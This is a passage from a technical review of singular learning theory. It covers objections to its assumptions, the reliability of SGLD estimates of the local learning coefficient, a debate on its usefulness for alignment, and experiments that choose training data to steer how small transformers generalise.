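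This share approaches 100% as the tolerance shrinks, but extremely slowly. An |xy| of 10⁻⁶ means a loss of 10⁻¹², which corresponds to about a trillion examples. A share of 90% would take about 10³⁹ examples. In this example, finite data are a problem even when the loss is smooth. It is a hard case for SLT, because the crossing has the same λ as the rest of the lines and differs only in multiplicity. Where λ differs, the odds grow as a power of n.

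Skalse calls the origin the most singular point of min(|x|, |y|), but the volume definition gives λ = 1 and m = 1 at every point on the axes, including the origin. This correctly implies that the posterior doesn't concentrate at the origin. The example therefore refutes the rule of thumb that the posterior always concentrates where lines of solutions cross, but it doesn't refute the use of volumes to compare solutions.

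The loss of a ReLU network also has creases, where it isn't analytic. Skalse doesn't think this matters much by itself, since an analytic function can closely approximate ReLU, but he expects problems when it is combined with infinite data. The objection doesn't apply to networks that use GELU, an analytic alternative to ReLU. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) note in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that GELU is now widely used.

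### Many weights and inexact singularities

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob sets SGD aside and argues that SLT often fails even for a Bayesian learner if the network is of realistic size. He agrees that SLT is mathematically correct, in that it holds for any fixed network given enough data, but he calls this "true but boring" because the amount needed is, in the worst case, exponential in some power of the number of weights. No one will ever have that much data for a network with a million weights.

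Vaintrob adds that the theorems need the singularity to be exact. For example, adding 0.0001w² to the earlier loss w⁴ raises λ from 1/4 to 1/2, the value for an ordinary quadratic minimum, because the new term is larger close enough to zero. In a real network, small mismatches between the architecture and the data would have the same effect. Exact symmetries such as rescaling survive, but he considers their contribution small compared with what researchers measure in experiments.

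The same example also suggests a reply, because the added term matters only at losses below about 10⁻⁸. With far fewer than 100 million examples, the term is undetectable, so the approximate singular model gives the useful value, 1/4, and the exact limit is irrelevant. Vaintrob accepts that this can happen. He also accepts that a worst-case argument proves little by itself, since theories of complex systems often work far better than their guarantees. The approximation works in this example because a wide gap separates the large term from the small one. He gives two cases in which he thinks nothing similar is available.

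The first is modular addition, for networks trained with a squared-error loss. Researchers analysed it with *mean-field theory*, a method from physics that describes many neurons by the distribution of their weights. They predicted, and experiments confirmed, that each neuron's incoming weights behave like an independent random draw from one fixed distribution, and that the network gets approximately correct answers by averaging over many neurons.

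To a first approximation, each neuron then contributes a fixed amount to the free energy. According to Vaintrob, this amount comes from an integral over the distribution of weights and is irrational, whereas λ is always rational. No neighbourhood of a singularity controls the result. The prediction holds until the number of examples becomes exponential in the number of neurons, so SLT can apply only beyond that point. Mean-field theory is also an idealisation, most accurate for wide networks, but here it is the theory whose predictions researchers have checked.

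The second case is the approximation of a large weight matrix by a product of two thinner ones, as in LoRA, a method for training large models with less compute. The answer depends on the matrix's *singular values*, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs along different directions. SLT gives an exact formula if some singular values are zero and the amount of data is large compared with the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one. In real networks, however, most singular values roughly follow a power law, with the i-th value proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5.

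With α = 0.4 and a first value of 1, the 100th value is 0.158 and the 1,000th is 0.063. Many values are small, but the 100th is only 0.4% larger than the 101st, so there is no natural place to cut the list and treat the rest as zero. Vaintrob reports that the SLT prediction for a matrix cut this way fails badly and doesn't even capture how the free energy grows with the amount of data.

He considers this case especially damning, but it is less well supported than the first. He leaves out most of the mathematics and calls the step from real training to matrix factorization "sketchy", because it freezes all the other layers of the network. He also acknowledges that the values that don't follow the power law might be the important ones.

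Murfet had already conceded in 2023 that SLT is "not yet a theory of deep learning", and named infinite data as one of his main doubts. But he regards whether the large-data formulas hold as an empirical question. He pointed to a study he had published that year with Zhongtian Chen and others of a toy model of *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The free energy formula worked surprisingly well there with relatively little data. Vaintrob was also more hopeful at the time, writing that realistic networks have enough data for approximate singularities to show up. The toy model is far too small to test Vaintrob's later argument about large numbers of weights, and Murfet left open whether the formula would be useful for large language models.

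Muta and Imaizumi have since proved several results about λ that don't require a Bayesian learner. They write that the evidence linking the local λ to generalisation had until then been purely empirical. Their first theorem concerns the number of directions in which the loss curves upwards at a minimum, and shows that this number is at most 2λ. For w⁴, for example, it is 0 and 2λ is 1/2. They also bound the gap between training error and true error for any weights within a distance δ of a global minimum. With high probability, the gap is at most

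96 √(2λKB/n) + Cδ² + η

where B is the largest possible loss near the minimum, K and C are constants that depend on the model, and η is a margin that one can make small when n is large. The number of weights doesn't appear explicitly, and the bound holds for any training method that ends up close enough to the minimum.

With λ = 10, n = 10,000 examples, and K = B = 1, the first term alone is 4.3, even though the loss can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.05 would take about 74 million examples. The Bayesian formula λ/n gives an error of 0.001 with the same λ and n, though it measures error differently.

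The theorem also assumes that training has come close to a global minimum, and doesn't show that SGD favours minima with low λ. It doesn't answer Vaintrob's objection either, because the number of weights stays fixed as the data grow, and the constants may depend on that number. The proofs require an analytic loss, and the experiments give some support to Skalse's worry about this requirement. In small GELU networks, estimates of 2λ roughly bounded the number of strongly curved directions, but the results for ReLU networks didn't clearly fit the theorem.

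Vaintrob nevertheless praises much of the experimental work presented as SLT, including Timaeus's studies of attention heads. In physical terms, λ-hat is a heat capacity, which measures how the average loss responds to stronger or weaker fluctuations in the weights. Researchers can measure it whether or not a singularity is nearby. He and Nina Panickssery found that in modular-addition networks, λ-hat tracks the description length of the learned algorithm, both when the network generalises and when it memorises.

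He would call such findings thermodynamic measurements rather than confirmations of SLT, because none of them depends on Watanabe's approximation being accurate. If he is right, λ-hat could be useful even where the theorems fail, and its usefulness wouldn't be evidence for them. He still hopes that singularities will prove important in some smaller set of variables other than the weights.

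## Whether the local learning coefficient can be measured and helps alignment

Vaintrob thinks λ-hat can be useful even where it doesn't scale as Watanabe's theory predicts. To be useful there, the estimates have to be reliable. To matter for alignment, they also have to give researchers information they couldn't get more easily by testing the network directly.

### Sampling without a guarantee

SGLD, which draws the posterior samples used to compute λ-hat, moves in small, noisy steps. If the steps were infinitely small, its long-run distribution would, under mild conditions, be exactly the posterior. Real steps have a finite size, which makes the sampling unreliable when the loss grows faster than quadratically.

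Suppose the posterior for a single weight w is proportional to exp(−w²). Leaving out the noise, each step moves the weight towards zero by εw, where ε is the step size, so the weight converges to zero from any starting point if ε is below 2. If the posterior is instead proportional to exp(−w⁴), each step moves the weight by 2εw³. With ε = 0.01, a weight at 5 moves to 2.5, but a weight at 11 jumps to −15.6, then to 61, then to about −4,400. This happens whenever the weight starts further than 1/√ε from zero, and a smaller ε only increases that distance. A sampler that starts near zero may run for a very long time before it gets that far out, but a proof that the sampler converges from any starting point has to account for this divergence.

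Deep linear networks have the same problem. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, prove that the loss of such a network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N. Existing proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient to grow no faster than roughly linearly. This is true only for N = 1, and in that case the loss isn't degenerate. Earlier work had shown that a version of the algorithm without minibatches diverges if the gradient grows faster than roughly linearly.

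Watanabe's theorem shows that λ-hat is accurate for large n if the samples stay in a bounded region around the solution. In practice, researchers only add a pull towards the solution, so samples can end up any distance from it and the theorem doesn't apply. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem.

Using small batches of data also removes the guarantee that the samples are unbiased. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, checked how much this matters by comparing SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons, both samplers gave almost identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. Small batches evidently did little harm there, though the comparison can't reveal an error that both samplers share.

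### Tests against known answers

Deep linear networks are also the best place to look for such errors, because a formula gives their true λ. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched the formula in networks of up to 100 million weights. But the formula gives the lowest λ of any perfect solution, and the randomly chosen solutions they tested could have had a higher λ.

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by constructing solutions whose individual λ they could calculate. They tested the most degenerate solutions in networks of up to about 100 million weights. They tested more typical solutions only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because calculating λ for those solutions becomes infeasible in larger networks.

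They compared five samplers: plain SGLD, two with momentum, and two with *preconditioning*, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. This lets a single step size suit both steep and flat directions. The preconditioned samplers use the rescaling rules of RMSProp and Adam, two common training methods. Each sampler was given 50,000 steps and a million training examples per problem.

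On the most degenerate solutions, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but at those step sizes many plain SGLD runs failed and returned no number. The preconditioned samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, their estimates varied less, and they more reliably ranked networks in the right order. Their advantage was clearest at 10 million weights and smaller at 100 million. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because its failures are easy to notice. If the step size is too large, its estimates rise far above d/2, the theoretical maximum, whereas the Adam version's estimates get worse gradually.

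For typical solutions, however, both preconditioned samplers systematically overestimated λ, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Plain SGLD was accurate for those solutions but underestimated λ for the most degenerate ones. Both biases exaggerate the difference in λ between typical and highly degenerate solutions, so they would be more likely to inflate a real change than to hide it. The samplers with momentum did best overall in these small networks, but nobody knows whether they would also do best on typical solutions of large networks.

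SGLD estimates were worse for a much smaller model. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) present an algorithm that calculates λ exactly for many models with two weights. They compared the exact values with SGLD estimates for networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer and square the values passed between layers.

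| Layers | True λ | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

The estimates all used the same sampler settings, so careful tuning might reduce these errors. The estimates in the table are at least in the right order, but others are not. When a two-layer network raises values to the fourth power instead of cubing them, the true λ falls from 0.188 to 0.150, while the estimate rises from 0.081 to 0.093.

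Estimates can be negative, which is impossible for λ itself. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, used a model with six features and two dimensions, whose solutions look like polygons. If the step size is too large, the sampler can move from the solution it is supposed to explore to another with lower loss, which lowers the average sampled loss and therefore the estimate. The pentagon's loss is about 0.02 higher than the hexagon's. With 5,000 examples, a fall of that size lowers the estimate by about 12, which is enough to make it negative because the pentagon's true λ is 7.

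To get good estimates, Chen and colleagues chose step sizes by hand, with the largest a hundred times the smallest, and discarded sampling runs that spent more than 5% of their time below the starting loss. This gave estimates of 7.7 for the pentagon and 9.0 for the hexagon, whose true value is 8.5. But such tuning is hard throughout a training run, because one doesn't know in advance which solutions the network will pass through. When they used one setting for whole training runs, some estimates were negative, although more degenerate solutions still got lower values.

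Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 data points. These are regular models, so λ should be about half the degree, but the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs covered a narrow range. Lakkapragada argues that restricting the inputs lets different coefficients give the same function. That can't be right, because two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients.

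A more likely cause is that the data barely constrain many of the coefficients. With inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the fifth power of the input is so close to zero on average that its coefficient adds less than 0.01 to the estimate, instead of the theoretical 0.5. With 500 data points, the estimate for a polynomial of degree 1,000 can't go much above 250, whatever the range of inputs. The estimator was counting the parameter directions that the data constrained, which is not the same as measuring the exponent in the infinite-data limit. Lakkapragada's estimates for two-layer linear networks of varying rank did follow the theoretical curve, but the fitted coefficients were 13% to 14% too small.

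### From linear networks to transformers

Success on linear networks is weaker evidence about transformers than one might expect from the number of weights. As Hitchcock and Hoogland point out, λ in a linear network is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of best weights. In general, half this number is only an upper limit on λ. For the loss w⁴, the limit is 1/2, but λ is 1/4. The benchmark therefore leaves out the kind of flatness that makes λ smaller than this limit. The two-weight networks include it, and SGLD did badly on them.

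Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried the samplers on individual attention heads in a small four-layer transformer. The RMSProp version gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD didn't. That is a good reason to prefer the RMSProp version, but nobody knows the true values for these heads. A sampler can be consistently wrong, as the RMSProp version was on typical linear solutions.

This matters less for finding stages in training, which only requires knowing when λ-hat rises or falls, than for predicting when the posterior will switch between two solutions, which requires the actual values. In the earlier example of two competing regions, underestimating both values of λ by 40% would move the predicted switch from about 117,000 examples to about 67,000.

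Lau and colleagues make only relative comparisons for ResNet18, an image classifier whose true λ is unknown. They found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered λ-hat and improved accuracy on new images, even where the training loss had fallen to zero in every case. So λ-hat can differ between networks with the same training loss. Such comparisons are reliable only if the sampler's errors are similar for all the networks, and a change in degeneracy can itself change those errors. Repeating the comparison with several samplers and step sizes would make it more convincing.

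### The argument over usefulness

In July 2024, Murfet debated the value of SLT for alignment with a sceptical commenter on an alignment forum. The sceptic thought the case for SLT came down to the value of understanding more about how SGD works. That is a reasonable motive for research, but the sceptic found it considerably weaker than a direct account of how the research would make AI safer.

The sceptic agreed that the theory had made some correct, non-trivial predictions in experiments so far, but denied that the experiments showed it to be useful, because in each case researchers could have answered the relevant questions by testing the network directly. A method would be more valuable where direct testing is impossible, and the sceptic saw no plausible way to extend these examples to such cases. Another concern was that phase transitions might be so common that looking for them reveals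 little. Murfet accepted that this was fair and cited the work on individual attention heads in response.

Murfet's own case begins with generalisation. Suppose a developer trains models to low loss and discards any that fail a set of safety tests. Many settings of the weights could pass, and some might behave badly in situations the tests don't cover. The data may not fully capture the developer's intentions, so it can't determine which kind of model training will produce. Among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian learning favours those with low λ, which makes λ an obvious quantity to study.

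This is a good argument for studying inductive biases, but it also assumes that SGD has a similar bias. It doesn't show that a lower local learning coefficient (λ) goes with better intentions. A harmful solution could be the simpler one, in which case the theory would at best provide a warning.

The sceptic also suspected that almost any test for large changes in a network would have found the stages that Timaeus reported in small transformers. Murfet replied by citing a more specific prediction he had made in mid-2023. He had used the free energy formula to predict stages in which the loss stays roughly constant while the LLC falls. He and his colleagues then found one such stage in small language models and two in transformers trained on linear regression. Murfet argued that without the theory nobody would have known which of thousands of possible measurements to watch. He conceded that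 standard measures of curvature might reveal some of these changes, but said they apparently didn't in one of the regression stages.

The prediction is evidence for the theory, since the loss curve gives no reason to expect the LLC to fall while the loss stays constant. But it doesn't show that these stages matter for safety. Murfet acknowledged this, saying that the proof is in the pudding and "the pudding has yet to arrive". The sceptic said that a notable improvement in predicting how models behave, even if only in some cases, would be a large update in SLT's favour.

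Lakkapragada later tested one prediction of this general kind, that the difference in free energy between memorising and generalising might determine how long a network takes to grok. The relation was weak across 168 networks that grokked on modular addition. In the toy model of superposition, even the direction of the relation depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions.

### Choosing training data to control generalisation

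Murfet, Hoogland and others developed the argument from generalisation in a 2025 position paper, *You Are What You Eat*, whose subtitle says that alignment requires understanding how data shapes structure and generalisation. This kind of argument can't pass the sceptic's test by itself. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) went further and tried to choose training data that would make networks generalise in a particular way.

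Their method starts with measurements of a network's internal structure, such as how far the weights of one attention head can vary before the loss rises. They estimate how the average of each measurement would change if a given piece of training data counted slightly more. These rates of change, called *susceptibilities*, form a matrix χ. A small change dh in the data then changes the measurements by

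dμ = χ dh

To produce a desired change dμ, they compute the smallest change in the data that would achieve it, dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. This method estimates the susceptibilities from posterior samples, so it has the sampling problems described above.

Wang and Murfet first applied it to a two-layer language model with three million parameters. Such models develop an *induction circuit*, a group of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. They used susceptibilities to identify the tokens most closely tied to this circuit, which were mainly parts of repeated phrases. They then gave these tokens zero, normal, double or quadruple weight in training, and trained four models at each weight. The circuit hardly formed at zero weight, but at quadruple weight it formed sooner, and the models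 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

The intervention worked, but the 2024 objection still applies. One doesn't need SLT to guess that a model will struggle to learn to continue repeated phrases if its training ignores them.

The next experiment is harder to dismiss. Small transformers learned to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly formed. The training data left out strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking that the brackets nest properly or by just counting them. On the omitted strings, a network that checks nesting scores close to 1, and one that counts scores close to 0. This is a miniature version of Murfet's alignment problem, since both kinds of network can perform equally well in training.

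Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would affect one rule's λ more than the other's. They found two types, generated more of each, and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data. Both rules give the same answer on every added string, so the added strings didn't directly show which rule was right.

| Training data | Intended effect | Average score on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
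| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Raise λ for nesting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Raise λ for counting | 0.497 |

An "almost nested" string is a correctly nested string followed by two extra closing brackets, such as (()))). Adding these strings raised the estimated λ of networks that check nesting but hardly changed it for networks that count brackets. All 100 new networks learned to count, as the theory predicted.

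Adding "almost equal" strings also moved the networks in the intended direction, but it did so by lowering λ for both rules, and more for nesting, instead of raising λ for counting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for their linear approximation. The change in behaviour matched the change in λ, as the theory predicts, but the susceptibilities did not correctly predict how λ would change.

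In this small setting, Wang and Murfet came closer to passing the sceptic's test than earlier work. They used a measurement inside the network to change its behaviour on strings left out of its training data, and predicted the direction correctly both times. However, they needed existing networks that followed each rule, which they identified by testing networks on the omitted strings. A developer worried about a dangerous form of generalisation may have no examples of it and no safe way to test for it. A stronger demonstration would also have to outperform simpler ways of choosing data, such as influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model's predictions.

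The effort to scale up this research is now part of a broader programme at Resolution, a nonprofit that Timaeus researchers helped to found. Resolution aims to raise $100–150 million initially and to employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Besides SLT, it is interested in game theory, the study of model personas, and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check). Its founders say that all of their bets could fail. They hope that scalable oversight will help to set the "knobs" that SLT might supply for shaping a model. In the bracket experiment, the right setting was easy to choose because Wang and Murfet knew which rule was correct.
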